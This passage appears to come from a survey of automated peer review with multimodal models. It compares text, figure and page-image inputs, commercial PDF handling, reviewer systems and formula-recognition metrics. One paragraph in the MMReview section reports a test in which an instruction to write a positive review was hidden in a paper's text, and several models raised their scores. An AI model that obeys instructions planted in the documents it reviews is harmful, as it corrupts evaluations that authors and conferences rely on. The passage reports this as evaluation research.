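The advantage of text over page images depended on which pages the models received. With five retrieved pages, models answered 82% of the questions correctly from text and 71% from images, although both search methods had put the right page in the top five for 78% of the questions. When Shorten and colleagues supplied only the correct page, the gap narrowed to 74% against 68%, or about eleven questions out of 180. With only a closely related wrong page, models answered 39% correctly from text and 12% from images. They appear to have been better at using scattered or partial information when it came as text.

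Xia and colleagues designed their experiment to separate finding a page from reading it. They took 1,173 digitally created documents, each with 16 to 24 pages of context, and wrote two questions about each, one that needed a single passage and one that needed two passages from different pages. For each question, a search system passed 16 page images to the reading model, and these included every page needed for the answer in 2,344 of the 2,346 questions.

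The model answered each question twice, first with only the 16 page images and then with the same images plus 16 short blocks of text from those pages. Software chose the blocks that shared the most words with the question. Because the text came from the same pages, any improvement had to come from evidence already in the images.

OCR text raised accuracy from 35% to 51% on the one-passage questions and from 15% to 29% on the two-passage questions. Text from the PDF's own text layer gave gains roughly twice as large. Much of the difference came from OCR errors. For each passage that a question depended on, the best OCR block contained on average only 76% of the words and symbols, and only about half of the passages were nearly intact.

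Xia and colleagues then tested whether the model had been unable to read the passages or unable to find them. They added image crops of the same blocks instead of the text, at the same resolution as the full pages. The crops gave about 90% of the improvement that the text did, while red boxes around the blocks on the full pages gave almost none. The model could therefore read the passages at that resolution, but it rarely used them when they were spread over 16 crowded pages.

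This is a serious problem for automated reviewing, because a conference paper with its appendix easily reaches 16 pages and nobody crops the relevant passage for the reviewer. A reviewer also has no question to use for selecting blocks of text, but selection turned out to be unnecessary. When Xia and colleagues added all the OCR text from the 16 pages in reading order, accuracy rose by 18 and 22 points, more than with the selected blocks.

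Most of these results come from a model with 2 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The text layer helped all six models that Xia and colleagues tested, but none had more than 8 billion parameters. Within the Qwen3-VL family, the gain on one-passage questions fell from 36 points for the smallest model tested to 23 for the largest. The gain may be much smaller in the large commercial models that people use for reviewing.

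### Why extracted text can hurt on charts

Xia and colleagues repeated the comparison on MMLongBench-Doc, an existing benchmark of long documents that labels the evidence for each answer as text, a table, a chart or a figure. Adding text made almost no difference to accuracy over all 838 questions that had an answer and labeled evidence, but the effect depended on the type of evidence. Accuracy rose by 8.5 points on questions whose only evidence was text and fell by 4.6 points on those whose only evidence was a chart or figure. It rose by about 2 points on questions with evidence in tables, including those that also drew on other kinds of evidence.

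The drop on charts is small, so extracted text may be unhelpful there rather than harmful, and Xia and colleagues describe its effect as neutral to harmful. The difference between text and charts is better supported, at 13.1 points (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 21.5).

They attribute the pattern to what a flat transcript leaves out. For Figure 3, the transcript omits the curves but keeps the authors' claim about them. The text therefore gives an easy but wrong answer to the question of which method is ahead at 13 billion parameters.

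In another test, Xia and colleagues added text from an unrelated document and accuracy hardly changed, so extra length alone doesn't seem to distract the model. The harm, if it is real, comes from text relevant to the question that doesn't contain the evidence. The risk could be greater for a reviewer than in these tests, because the text around a figure is usually the claim the reviewer is supposed to check.

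### What commercial models receive from an uploaded PDF

A researcher who uploads a manuscript to a commercial model leaves the conversion to the provider. The three largest providers all use both text and page images, according to their developer documentation.

| Interface | From a PDF | Detail of the page images |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Responses API) | Extracted text and page images | Low or high |
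| Anthropic (Claude API) | Extracted text and page images | Depends on the model's image size limit |
| Google (Gemini API) | Page images and the file's "native text" | 280, 560 or 1,120 tokens a page |

The default detail setting affects how test results should be interpreted. According to OpenAI's *File inputs*, the automatic setting means high detail for GPT-5.6 and later models, and low detail for earlier ones. An experimenter who sent a PDF to an older model without changing the setting was testing it on low-detail page images, along with the extracted text. If that model missed the crossing in Figure 3, the page image may not have been detailed enough to show it.

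Anthropic's *PDF support* converts each page into an image and allows up to 600 pages per request, or 100 for models with a smaller input limit. Anthropic estimates that the extracted text typically takes 1,500 to 3,000 tokens a page, in addition to the image tokens. According to *Visual Intelligence in Claude*, a summary of Anthropic's rules by the software vendor Stream, an image takes one token per 28 × 28 pixel patch, as in Qwen2.5-VL, up to about 1,600 tokens in older models and 4,800 from Claude 4.7 on. If Anthropic renders pages as large as these limits allow, 7-point type would be about 11 pixels tall in the older models and 19 or 20 in the newer ones.

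Google's default is 560 tokens a page for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4, less than half of what Konan and colleagues used. The table in Google's *Media resolution* lists native text with the low, medium and high settings but not with the default. The default has the same token count as medium and presumably works the same way. A Google token may cover a different area from a 28-pixel patch, so the token count can't be converted into a type height. According to Google Cloud's *Document understanding*, OCR for scanned PDFs is off by default, so a scanned paper with no text layer probably reaches the model only as page images.

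Extracted text can differ from what a human reader sees on the page, so a model given both the page image and the extracted text has to deal with any conflict between them.

Other file types lose much more. OpenAI's interface extracts only the text from a Word document, dropping images and charts, and the company advises users to convert such files to PDF first. Gemini models also receive non-PDF documents as plain text, according to Google's *Document understanding*. In Anthropic's chat application, the result can depend on where the user puts the file. Files stored in a project are limited to text extraction, except for "multimodal PDFs", according to Anthropic's *What kinds of documents can I upload to Claude*. An author who uploads the Word version of a manuscript to one of these services may therefore get a text-only review from a model that can read figures.

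## Multimodal reviewer systems and the reviews they write

Developers of dedicated reviewing systems can choose how the system takes in a paper, and most have chosen text. *Multimodal Peer Review Simulation with Actionable To-Do Recommendations for Community-Aware Manuscript Revisions* compares a new system with seven earlier review generators, including DeepReview, CycleResearcher and OpenReviewer, and lists none of the seven as able to process images. The comparison omits MAMORX and Agent Reviewers, two earlier systems whose developers call them multimodal, so text-only systems make up slightly less of the field than the comparison suggests.

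### A simulator that combines text and page images

The new system simulates peer review for authors who want criticism before they submit. Its developers built it for authors because they consider it unethical for reviewers to have a language model write their entire review. The author uploads a PDF and selects a conference, and the software prepares the text and page images in parallel.

To shorten the text, the software matches sentences to sections and then splits the paper repeatedly into smaller clusters. It looks for the set of clusters $C$ that maximises

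$$B(C) + \alpha E(C)$$

where $B$ is high when the breaks fall at sudden changes in the density of content, $E$ is high when the clusters are similar in size, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. The model receives a layered summary built on these clusters. Neither term depends on whether a claim rests on a particular number, so the 72.1 in Table 2 of the invented paper gets no special protection.

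The software scales its four-page composite images to a fixed resolution and gives them, with the summary, to a multimodal model such as GPT-4o. The prompt follows the reviewer guidelines of ICLR, a large machine learning conference, and includes an instruction to engage with the figures and tables.

The developers tuned this prompt on more than 1,000 published reviews. The model drafted a review, the software compared it with a human review of the same paper, and a "critique–refine" step adjusted the prompt to make the two more alike. The software scored their similarity as a weighted sum of ROUGE, which counts shared words and phrases, and BERTScore, which compares meaning. This tuning favours resemblance to the human reviews, so a draft would gain nothing by pointing out the crossing curves in Figure 3 if the human reviewer had overlooked them.

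The system also retrieves reviews from OpenReview, the site where ICLR publishes them. It finds the two papers at the chosen conference whose titles and abstracts are most similar to the manuscript's, and summarises how reviewers judged them. The summary leaves out anything specific to those papers, so it can show the model what reviewers at that conference usually look for, but it contains no information about the manuscript's figures.

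Each comment in the finished review must cite a page, section or figure. The system then turns the comments into a to-do list. Each item, such as improving the caption of Figure 3 on page 5, includes an action, a reason and a location. The location makes a comment easier for the author to check, but it doesn't show that the model looked at the figure, because a model that has read only the caption can cite the figure too.

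Five researchers compared the system's reviews of 30 ICLR papers with reviews from reduced versions of it, all running on GPT-4o. They preferred the full system to the text-only version in 68% of comparisons, to the version with text and images but no retrieval in 87%, and to the image-only version in every comparison. The full system won 33% of its comparisons with the human reviews and tied 50%.

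Removing retrieval therefore weakened the system more than removing the images did. Retrieval affects the style and coverage of a review, so the researchers may have preferred reviews that looked more like a normal one for the conference. When text alone won, the developers found that its reviews concentrated more on technical detail. Images alone may have failed completely because the type in a four-page composite was too small to read.

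None of the 30 papers contained a known error for the system to find. The five researchers also counted the improvements an author could act on, and found an average of five in a to-do list and two in an ordinary review. This count measures how usable the advice is, so it could include mistaken advice. The developers also report an overall increase of 57.6%, which doesn't fit those averages.

For privacy, the developers suggest running the system on a local model such as DeepSeek-R1 or Llama-3.2-90B-Vision. DeepSeek-R1 accepts only text, so Gao and colleagues had to test it without images. An author who chose it would get a text-only review, although the developers present the system as multimodal.

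### Other multimodal reviewers and the conference pilots

MAMORX and Agent Reviewers both divide the work among several agents, which are language models with separate roles and instructions. MAMORX adds knowledge from outside the paper. Agent Reviewers uses agents with expertise in particular fields and a shared memory.

Dividing the work among agents lets a developer give one of them a large, sharp image of each figure, so it doesn't have to find one plot among many crowded pages. But that agent also needs the relevant claim. If it receives only Figure 3 and its caption, it can see that the curves cross but can't tell that the authors claim otherwise. Another agent that reads only the results section has the claim but not the curves. The system can find the contradiction only if some agent receives both, or if the figure agent mentions the crossing in its notes without knowing that it matters.

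Zhuang and colleagues describe work on figures, tables and formulas in automated reviewing, including MAMORX, as exploratory and narrow. They attribute this mainly to a shortage of data. They classify even the Agent Reviewers dataset, which has more than 38,000 papers and 144,000 reviews, as text only.

Conferences have already used language models in real reviewing. Zhuang and colleagues mention a pilot at AAAI-26, a general AI conference, where models drafted comments to support the human reviewers. They also mention an experiment at ICLR 2025, where several models gave reviewers feedback on their reviews. According to Konan and colleagues, such feedback led 27% of the reviewers who received it to revise their reviews.

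Descriptions of these systems often omit the input format. Neither Zhuang and colleagues nor Konan and colleagues say whether the models in the AAAI-26 pilot received figures. Konan and colleagues also discuss Stanford's agentic reviewer, which anyone can use online, and The AI Scientist, which automates research and reviews the resulting papers, but do not specify what input the reviewing model receives in either system.

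The prompt also doesn't show whether the model received extracted text or page images. Konan and colleagues wrote a prompt in the style of The AI Scientist's reviewer and used it on both, with the same models. Anyone who reports that such a reviewer missed an error in a figure therefore needs to specify how the paper was converted as well as which model was used.

### What the input changes in MMReview

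MMReview, which tests 21 models on 13 tasks, is the broadest comparison of input routes for reviewing. To choose the papers, Gao and colleagues had a model summarise each candidate twice, once from the abstract and once from the full text, and favoured those whose summaries differed most. This selects papers with a lot of information in the body, but not necessarily in the figures.

The published scores are averages for groups of models of similar size. The group of large models includes five for text but presumably only three for images, because DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 can't process images. A difference between the text and image averages may therefore come from the change of models. The second column of numbers below corrects for this by averaging the text scores of only the three models that accept images (ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash).

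| Task (better direction) | Text, five models | Text, three models | Text with figures | Page images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, similarity to human reviews (higher) | 3.87 | 3.86 | 3.82 | 3.50 |
| Strengths, similarity (higher) | 3.88 | 3.87 | 3.86 | 3.72 |
| Weaknesses, similarity (higher) | 2.91 | 2.84 | 2.78 | 2.68 |
| Soundness score, error (lower) | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Presentation score, error (lower) | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
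| Overall score, error (lower) | 3.48 | 3.44 | 3.48 | 3.53 |
| Overall score after step-by-step review, error (lower) | 3.45 | 3.31 | 3.34 | 3.36 |
| Overall score from a human review, error (lower) | 1.73 | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.39 |
| Accept or reject from human reviews, % correct (higher) | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.8 | 78.0 |
| Better of two papers, % correct (higher) | 67.9 | 69.1 | 66.0 | 63.9 |
| Reversed strengths, error (lower) | 3.36 | 3.54 | 3.25 | 2.85 |
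| Reversed weaknesses, error (lower) | 1.41 | 1.72 | 1.37 | 1.60 |
| Hidden instruction, change in score (lower) | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.40 | – |

Text alone is as good as the other inputs, or slightly better, on nearly every task that involves writing or scoring a review. In the published averages, figures appear to reduce the error in the overall score after a step-by-step review from 3.45 to 3.34, but this improvement disappears when every average covers the same three models. Page images give clearly worse summaries. They also give worse choices between two papers, but that task has only 96 pairs, so a five-point drop is about five pairs.

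Some of these differences are probably noise. The error varies between 1.35 and 1.59 across paper formats even when the model scores a paper from a human review, where the format should hardly matter. The overall score is also wrong by about 3.5 points on a ten-point scale, so a change of a few hundredths means little.

The four smallest models can also be compared fairly because they all accept images. Their overall scores moved closer to human scores, with error falling from 3.63 with text to 3.24 with figures and 2.93 with page images. But their accuracy at choosing the better of two papers fell from 60% with text to 57% with figures and 55% with page images, where guessing would get 50%.

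Images helped most against the attacks, though not for every model. When Gao and colleagues hid an instruction to write a positive review in the paper's text, Qwen2.5-VL-32B raised its score for 78% of papers with text alone and for 48% when it also had the figures. The share barely changed for ChatGPT-4o, from 36% to 34%, and rose for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 19% to 28%. Gao and colleagues suggest that images help a model judge a paper's quality. The extra input may also just make the hidden instruction less prominent, which would require no understanding of the figures.

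The tasks with reversed comments come closer to checking evidence, because the model has to decide whether the altered comment is true of the paper. The three large models did better on reversed strengths and reversed weaknesses when they had images. However, seven of the 21 models had the same error, 2.99, on the reversed strengths with text alone. This suggests that they gave nearly the same answer every time and makes the task hard to interpret as a test of reading.

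The soundness scores show the same pattern more clearly. Only 32 papers have a human soundness score on the 1-to-4 scale. With text alone, six models each had an average error of 0.47 for soundness and 0.44 for presentation, which is what a model gets if it is one point off on 15 and 14 of the 32 papers, respectively. Six models are unlikely to get the same two errors by judging each paper separately, but they would if they all gave every paper the same score, such as 3.

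With page images, the models with 7 to 32 billion parameters averaged exactly 0.47 and 0.44 as a group. The large models, which presumably varied their scores more, had larger errors. Gao and colleagues call it surprising that smaller models were better at judging soundness. If the smaller models were repeating one number, they ranked first on this measure without judging soundness at all.

Gao and colleagues also find that most of the commercial models agree best with human reviewers in engineering. The errors for engineering and natural sciences are all multiples of one third, such as 1.33 and 5.67, which suggests that each may come from as few as three papers. The collection's coverage of 17 fields is a strength, but the scores can't support conclusions about individual fields.

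### Predicting acceptance from page images

PaperScorer, by Konan and colleagues, tests the value of page images on far more papers, but it only predicts acceptance or rejection and gives no reasons. One training set has 25,000 ICLR submissions, and another has about 83,000 papers from the preprint site arXiv. The team labelled an arXiv paper as accepted if its title appeared in a conference's proceedings. Both sets are half accepted and half rejected, so guessing is right 50% of the time.

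The text version reads parsed text that includes tables and formulas but no figures. The vision version reads an image of every page. The team removed author names, page headers and references from both, deleting them from the text and painting over them in white in the images.

| System | Input | ICLR accuracy | arXiv accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperScorer | Page images | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| PaperScorer | Text | 66.0% | 74.2% |
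| PaperScorer | Ten pages in one image | 66.1% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Page images | 65.1% | 68.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Text | 62.8% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Page images | 63.4% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Text | 64.4% | 66.0% |
| Simple features | Counts from the paper | 61.1% | 62.5% |

These accuracies are better than they look because conference decisions are partly random. In experiments at NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, two committees judged the same papers and disagreed on about 23% of them. Konan and colleagues estimate from this that even an ideal predictor would reach only about 80% accuracy on a balanced set, though they describe the estimate as loose.

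PaperScorer did better with page images than with text on both datasets, and the differences were statistically significant. The general-purpose models showed only small differences between the two formats, none of them significant after the team adjusted each model's acceptance threshold. GPT-5.5 did slightly better with text on ICLR.

PaperScorer's advantage also depends on model size and training data. In the 3-billion-parameter versions, the vision and text models were both 67.1% accurate on ICLR. Compared with the 7-billion-parameter versions reported above, the vision model was 1.2 points less accurate and the text model 1.1 points more accurate. When trained on a smaller arXiv set of 25,000 papers, the vision model reached 71.5% on arXiv and the text model 71.7%. The benefit of page images is probably real, but it is too small to appear in every comparison.

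### Content or appearance

Page images add the plots and diagrams, but they also show how professional a paper looks. Jia-Bin Huang proposed in *Deep Paper Gestalt* (2018) that a classifier could predict acceptance from a paper's visual appearance. Konan and colleagues point out that the original evidence mixed appearance with clues to the authors and the venue. Huang also used workshop papers in place of rejected ones, so the classifier could have learned to recognise workshop papers.

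They removed most of these clues and still found results that fit Huang's idea. Their strongest evidence is the version that puts ten pages into one image, which lost little accuracy although most of the text was illegible. A model that can't read most of a paper's words can't be checking its arguments, so appearance plausibly explains much of the model's accuracy.

However, the text version reached 66.0% without any layout information. Evidently both kinds of input contain enough information to predict many decisions, and some of it is very simple. Konan and colleagues trained a basic statistical model on counts such as paper length, sentence length and references to figures, and it reached 61.1% on ICLR. Paper length was the strongest sign of acceptance. Text files and page images both show roughly how long a paper is, even if the words in the images are illegible.

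Traces of the review process may also help the vision model. The ICLR papers are versions revised after the authors replied to reviewers, and some authors mark their changes in coloured type, which is visible in a page image but absent from extracted text. If promising papers are revised more, coloured type could help to predict acceptance. It can't explain the advantage on arXiv, where the team regenerated the pages from LaTeX without the colour. But authors uploaded many of the accepted arXiv papers after review, so the reviewers' advice may have made these papers look more polished.

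Konan and colleagues call the role of appearance a conjecture and acknowledge that they can't yet explain why the model favours one paper over another. A test that blanked out the figures but kept the layout, or set every paper in the same plain design, would help tell the two explanations apart.

PaperScorer's prediction is probably a poor guide to whether a figure contains errors. If someone swapped the colours of the two curves in Figure 3, the figure would show the opposite result at every size, but the page would look just as professional and the paper would be the same length. The prediction would probably barely change, and Konan and colleagues did not train PaperScorer to detect such errors.

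### Expanding a human reviewer's judgement

In the system Lu and colleagues built, a human supplies the verdict and the model writes the supporting comment. A reviewer might type "the results don't support the claim", and the model would look for evidence in the paper. The human has to notice the problem, so a text-only model could help write up an objection to Figure 3 that it could not have raised itself.

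The large-scale tests replaced the reviewer with a simulated judgement, made up of the topic of a real reviewer's comment, such as "result", and whether the reviewer had listed it as a strength or a weakness. The models then predicted scores for 100 reviews. The table compares text-only and vision models from the Qwen3 family. The percentages are the share of predictions within half a point of the human score, first without the judgement and then with it. The last column measures word overlap with the human review when the model had the judgement.

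| Model | Input | Soundness | Overall score | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Text | 60% → 54% | 55% → 56% | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Page images | 72% → 73% | 57% → 71% | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | Text | 82% → 76% | 81% → 79% | 18.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | Text | 62% → 65% | 48% → 51% | 18.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Page images | 65% → 70% | 52% → 58% | 16.7 |

At the same size, the vision models came closer to the human scores, while the text models came closer to the human wording, so which kind is the better reviewer depends on the measure. The text-only model with 14 billion parameters beat both vision models on scores. Even the comparisons at equal size don't isolate the effect of page images, because the vision and text models also differ in their training.

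Lu and colleagues also had another language model, o3-mini, check whether the evidence in a generated comment supported the reviewer's judgement. Of the first drafts that had passed the earlier topic checks, 61% from the smaller vision model and 57% from the text model of the same size also passed this one. The rates were 64% for the larger vision model and 66% for the larger text model. Again, page images made no visible difference. Two human graders agreed with o3-mini's verdicts on evidence 72% of the time, so the check is informative but far from exact.

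The human reviewer's judgement itself had a larger effect in some cases. Qwen3-VL-8B predicted the overall score within half a point for 57% of reviews without the judgement and 71% with it. The gain came from giving the model part of the reviewer's opinion, which its score then matched, and not from a better assessment of the paper.

### Why agreement with reviewers does not show that errors were caught

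If a human reviewer of the invented paper overlooks the crossing curves and gives it 3 out of 4 for soundness, an automated reviewer that also overlooks them and gives 3 has an error of zero. One that notices the false claim and gives 2 has an error of 1, so the measure penalises it for being right. This happens often if human reviewers miss most serious errors, and in the PRISM benchmark they found only 31% of the critical flaws.

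Agreement can also be high for reasons unrelated to errors. A score combines novelty, writing, the strength of the experiments and the reviewer's taste. Most papers receive scores in a narrow range, so a model can do well by predicting the usual score, as several models in MMReview apparently did.

Konan and colleagues gave PaperScorer's estimate of a paper's chance of acceptance to Claude Code, an agent that can inspect both the text and the page images. The agent's accuracy in predicting decisions rose from 63.0% to 70.6%, and its reviews became more similar to the human ones. This improvement came from a single number that contained no information about any particular figure, table or equation.

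FMMD allows a more direct comparison because its labels include both decisions and specific complaints about figures. Zhuang and colleagues trained the same vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, separately for each task. One task was to predict whether reviewers had approved an article. Another was to judge whether a figure, its caption and some of the surrounding text were consistent. Guessing would be right half the time on both.

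| Task | Input | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict approval | Article text | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| Predict approval | Article text and figures | 62.9% | 74.6% |
| Detect an inconsistency | Figure with nearby sentence | 53.7% | 59.6% |
| Detect an inconsistency | Figure with nearby paragraph | 50.5% | 58.0% |

Figures raised the accuracy of approval predictions by about six points, both before and after training. This doesn't show that the model used them to check claims. The approved articles were final versions and the rejected ones were first versions, and revision often affects the figures, so the model may have learned to recognise a revised paper. The test sets are also small, at about 128 articles, so six points is roughly eight articles.

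The trained model was much worse at the task that required checking the figure. Given the figure and a nearby sentence, it found 58% of the inconsistencies, up from 41% before training, and 61% of the inconsistencies it flagged were real. Giving it a longer passage made it slightly less accurate overall.

Flaws in the labels probably make the model look somewhat worse than it is. A reviewer may have complained that a figure conflicted with a sentence elsewhere in the article, which the model never received. The figures labeled consistent came from approved articles with no recorded complaints about figures, but some may contain errors that nobody noticed. If the model correctly flagged one of these errors, the scoring would count it as a mistake.

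Zhuang and colleagues also trained the model to write comments about figures, using 4,088 figures paired with reviewers' criticisms. After training, its comments shared more words and phrases with the human ones, but this measure has the same weakness as agreement on scores. A typical reviewer comment, such as "The axis labels are too small to read", can closely match a human comment on one figure but be false of another.

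A better use of FMMD would be to test specific complaints. It links each review to the exact version of the article the reviewer read, and includes the later versions and the authors' replies. A researcher could give a model the version with the faulty figure and see whether it raises the reviewer's objection without a hint, then give it the corrected version and see whether it drops the objection. The second step would identify a model that makes the same complaint about every figure.

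## Reading and checking equations

An automated reviewer can misread a symbol in an equation, or read every symbol correctly and still not notice that the formula is wrong.

### Equation 4 in four forms

Equation 4 of the invented paper, $L(N) = cN^{-\alpha}$, can reach a model in any of these forms:

| Form | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| LaTeX source | `L(N) = cN^{-\alpha}` |
| A parser's LaTeX | `L ( N ) = c \, N ^ { - \alpha } \tag { 4 }` |
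| Text layer | `L(N) = cN−α (4)` |
| Pixels | A strip of the page in which the exponent fills one or two vision tokens |

The first two look different but produce the same formula. The text layer keeps every character but doesn't show that the last two are superscripts. An image preserves everything if it is sharp enough.

A little damage is enough to change the mathematics. Suppose $c$ is 2, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $N$ is the model size in billions of parameters:

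| Formula as read | Loss at 1B | Loss at 13B |
|---|---|---|
| $cN^{-\alpha}$ (correct) | 2.00 | 1.55 |
| $cN^{\alpha}$ (minus sign lost) | 2.00 | 2.58 |
| $cN - \alpha$ (superscript lost) | 1.90 | 25.90 |

All three formulas are well-formed and plausible, so a reader can't detect the damage from the formula alone. Both damaged versions contradict the sentence "loss falls as models grow", so a model that reads either one has good reason to report an error that isn't in the paper. A model can also hide a real error by silently correcting a misprint in the exponent as it transcribes.

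### From an image to LaTeX

Early formula recognisers applied hand-coded grammar rules to the layout of symbols, such as the rule that a small raised symbol is an exponent. Current ones are neural networks that learn the layout from images paired with LaTeX. An encoder turns the picture into vectors, and a decoder writes LaTeX one token at a time, basing each choice on the picture and the tokens it has already written. Because the decoder has learned which symbols usually follow others, its mistakes tend to look like real mathematics.

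Some systems transcribe the whole page at once. Others first locate each formula and then transcribe a crop of it. *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes this second approach for a small parser with 0.8 billion parameters. Cropping should make small signs easier to read. The minus sign in Equation 4 is only half a pixel thick on a shrunken page image, but about 1.4 pixels thick in a crop taken at 300 dots per inch.

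The Xiaomi team also checks formulas by rendering them as images, though only to produce training data. Eight other parsers transcribe each crop. If the three that agree best with the rest do not agree closely enough with one another, a larger model compares a rendering of the proposed LaTeX with the original crop and corrects the differences. Anyone preparing a paper for an automated reviewer could do the same with its important equations, since a missing minus sign is much easier to spot by comparing two images than by reading LaTeX.

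### Why comparing strings fails

Developers have scored transcriptions by comparing their LaTeX with the correct LaTeX, using edit distance and BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts the runs of tokens that two texts share. Both measures can give a correct transcription a low score because LaTeX offers many ways to write the same formula.

*Image Over Text* (2024) shows that comparing LaTeX code can penalise a correct transcription of an equation. For $(x+y)+z=x+(y+z)$, the reference answer used `\left(` and `\right)` for the brackets and the model used plain ones. The printed formulas are identical, but the transcription scored 0.449 out of 1 on BLEU, and its normalised edit distance was 0.571 instead of 0. Another transcription had a 2 in place of a $z$ but scored better on both measures because its LaTeX style was closer to the reference. Developers can standardise the LaTeX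 before comparing it, but they would have to list every pair of commands that print the same symbol, and extension packages keep adding more.

The alternative proposed in *Image Over Text* is character detection matching (CDM), which compares printed formulas. The software prints both versions with every symbol in its own colour, so that it can find each symbol's exact position. It then pairs the symbols of one version with those of the other, looking for the pairing with the lowest total cost. A pair costs more if the symbols differ, if they are far apart, or if they come at different points in the LaTeX. Next it discards pairs of unlike symbols, and pairs whose positions do not fit a common shift and rescaling of the formula. The score is

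$$\text{CDM} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of pairs left, $FP$ the number of unmatched symbols in the transcription, and $FN$ the number of unmatched symbols in the reference.

CDM solves the problem of the brackets, but it weights all symbols equally. Equation 4 has nine symbols. A transcription that loses the minus sign reverses the meaning, but it matches the other eight symbols and scores 16/17, or 0.94. One that reads $\alpha$ as the letter $a$ scores lower, at 16/18, or 0.89, because it leaves an unmatched symbol in both the transcription and the reference.

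Horn and Keuper (2025), in *Benchmarking Document Parsers on Mathematical Formula Extraction from PDFs*, found formulas that had perfect CDM scores despite misplaced superscripts or subscripts. This may be because the software checks positions in several rounds, to allow for formulas broken over two lines. If an exponent has dropped to the baseline, a later round may treat it as a second line and accept it.

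The two papers report different results on how well CDM reflects human judgement. In the first, annotators saw the BLEU and CDM scores for 1,008 transcriptions without knowing which was which. They preferred the CDM score in 64% of cases and found both acceptable in 32%. Horn and Keuper asked 30 people to rate 250 transcriptions from 0 to 10, and found a correlation of only 0.34 between CDM and the ratings. Text similarity did not correlate with the ratings, but scores from a language model, GPT-5 mini, did, at 0.78.

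These results are compatible. The first study shows that CDM beats BLEU, which is a weak baseline. The second tests whether CDM separates serious errors from trivial ones, which is what matters for reviewing, and it excludes the easy cases where CDM and the language model both gave full marks. The language model isn't a perfect judge either. Horn and Keuper report that it sometimes misses subtle errors in meaning, which could include a lost sign.

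### Current scores

Horn and Keuper tested parsers on 100 artificial pages with 2,052 formulas from Wikipedia and used GPT-5 mini as the judge. The CDM scores below are from *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* and cover the real pages of OmniDocBench v1.6.

| System | Horn and Keuper (0 to 10) | OmniDocBench v1.6 (CDM × 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-OCR-0 | – | 98.5 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | – | 97.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.75 | 96.0 |
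| PaddleOCR-VL | 9.65 | 95.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 9.76 | 92.6 |
| dots.ocr | 9.43 | 90.0 |
| Mistral OCR | 8.66 | 89.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 88.2 |
| Marker | – | 85.2 |
| PyPDF | 7.69 | – |
| GROBID | 5.70 | – |

The best systems now read most printed formulas correctly, but their exact ranking means little. Xiaomi's developers used CDM both to choose training labels and as a reward during training, so their model may have adapted to the metric. CDM also can't process the Unicode symbols that some parsers write in place of LaTeX commands. Horn and Keuper say dots.ocr often does this, which may explain why it does better in their test than on OmniDocBench.

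PyPDF's score of 7.69 seems high for a tool that flattens every exponent. About 69% of the formulas were inline, short enough to fit in a line of text. A judge that has the correct formula can easily identify what a flattened version was meant to be, but a reviewer has only the flattened version.

GROBID came last of the 21 systems, which matters because it has been widely used. Horn and Keuper note that S2ORC, a large collection of research papers, contains 8.1 million papers parsed from PDF with GROBID and only 1.5 million with LaTeX source. Text parsed this way contains a lot of damaged mathematics. Training on it may make models better at guessing what a broken formula meant or less likely to flag one, and either effect would be a problem in a reviewer.

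As with tables, the average score can be high even when many formulas contain some fault. In 2024 tests reported in *Image Over Text*, the commercial recogniser Mathpix had a CDM score of 0.957 on full pages from recent papers, but only 63% of its formulas were perfect. On cropped formulas it scored 0.948 and only 21% were perfect, mostly because it left out the comma or full stop at the end. The missing punctuation is harmless, but missing minus signs would lower the average no more than missing commas do.

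### Parsing damage reported as errors

Pilot experiments for SPOT, a benchmark of published papers with errors that their authors have acknowledged, provide direct evidence that damaged formulas mislead models that look for errors. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, converted each PDF to text with LlamaParse, a commercial parser. The models mistook formatting artefacts, particularly in mathematical expressions, for errors in the original papers.

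The team then had GPT-4.1 correct the extracted text of each page. They gave it the text with roughly eight images, one of the whole page and the rest of single equations and paragraphs. Finally, people checked every page to make sure that each known error was still visible and accurately reproduced.

The pilot shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. The repair probably missed some of the damage, since the human check concentrated on the known errors. A damaged formula elsewhere in the paper could still cause a false report, and SPOT counts every report that matches no known error against the model. For anyone without time to audit each page, it is worth checking the printed equation before believing a complaint about it.

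### Judging an equation when reading is easy

An experimenter can test judgement alone by giving the model clean LaTeX. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2024) did this for one task in *AAAR-1.0*, a benchmark of research skills later published at ICML 2025. They chose LaTeX source because PDF parsers add noise to equations.

The equations came from papers accepted at computational linguistics conferences from 2019 to 2023. For each one, GPT-4 wrote three false versions based on the surrounding text. GPT-4 also checked the false versions for symbols the paper never defines, which would make them too easy to catch. The team dropped any equation whose three false versions all contained undefined symbols. Five senior PhD students then reviewed the rest, which left 1,049 original equations and 3,147 false ones. A model received one equation at a time, with up to 1,000 words of the paper on each side, and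 had to decide whether the equation was correct.

Lou and colleagues report F1, which combines the share of accepted equations that are correct with the share of correct equations that the model accepts. A model that accepts every equation scores 40%, and the best model, o3-mini, scored 48%. The last two columns below are calculated from the published scores and show the results as a reviewer would see them.

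| Model | F1 | False versions caught | Correct equations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 48% | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47% | 39% | 14% |
| o1-preview | 46% | 36% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 23% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 56% | 41% |

The models could tell correct equations from false ones to some extent, but not well enough to be useful in reviewing real papers, where correct equations far outnumber false ones. In a paper with 100 equations, two of them false, a checker with o3-mini's error rates would catch one false equation and wrongly reject about 20 correct ones.

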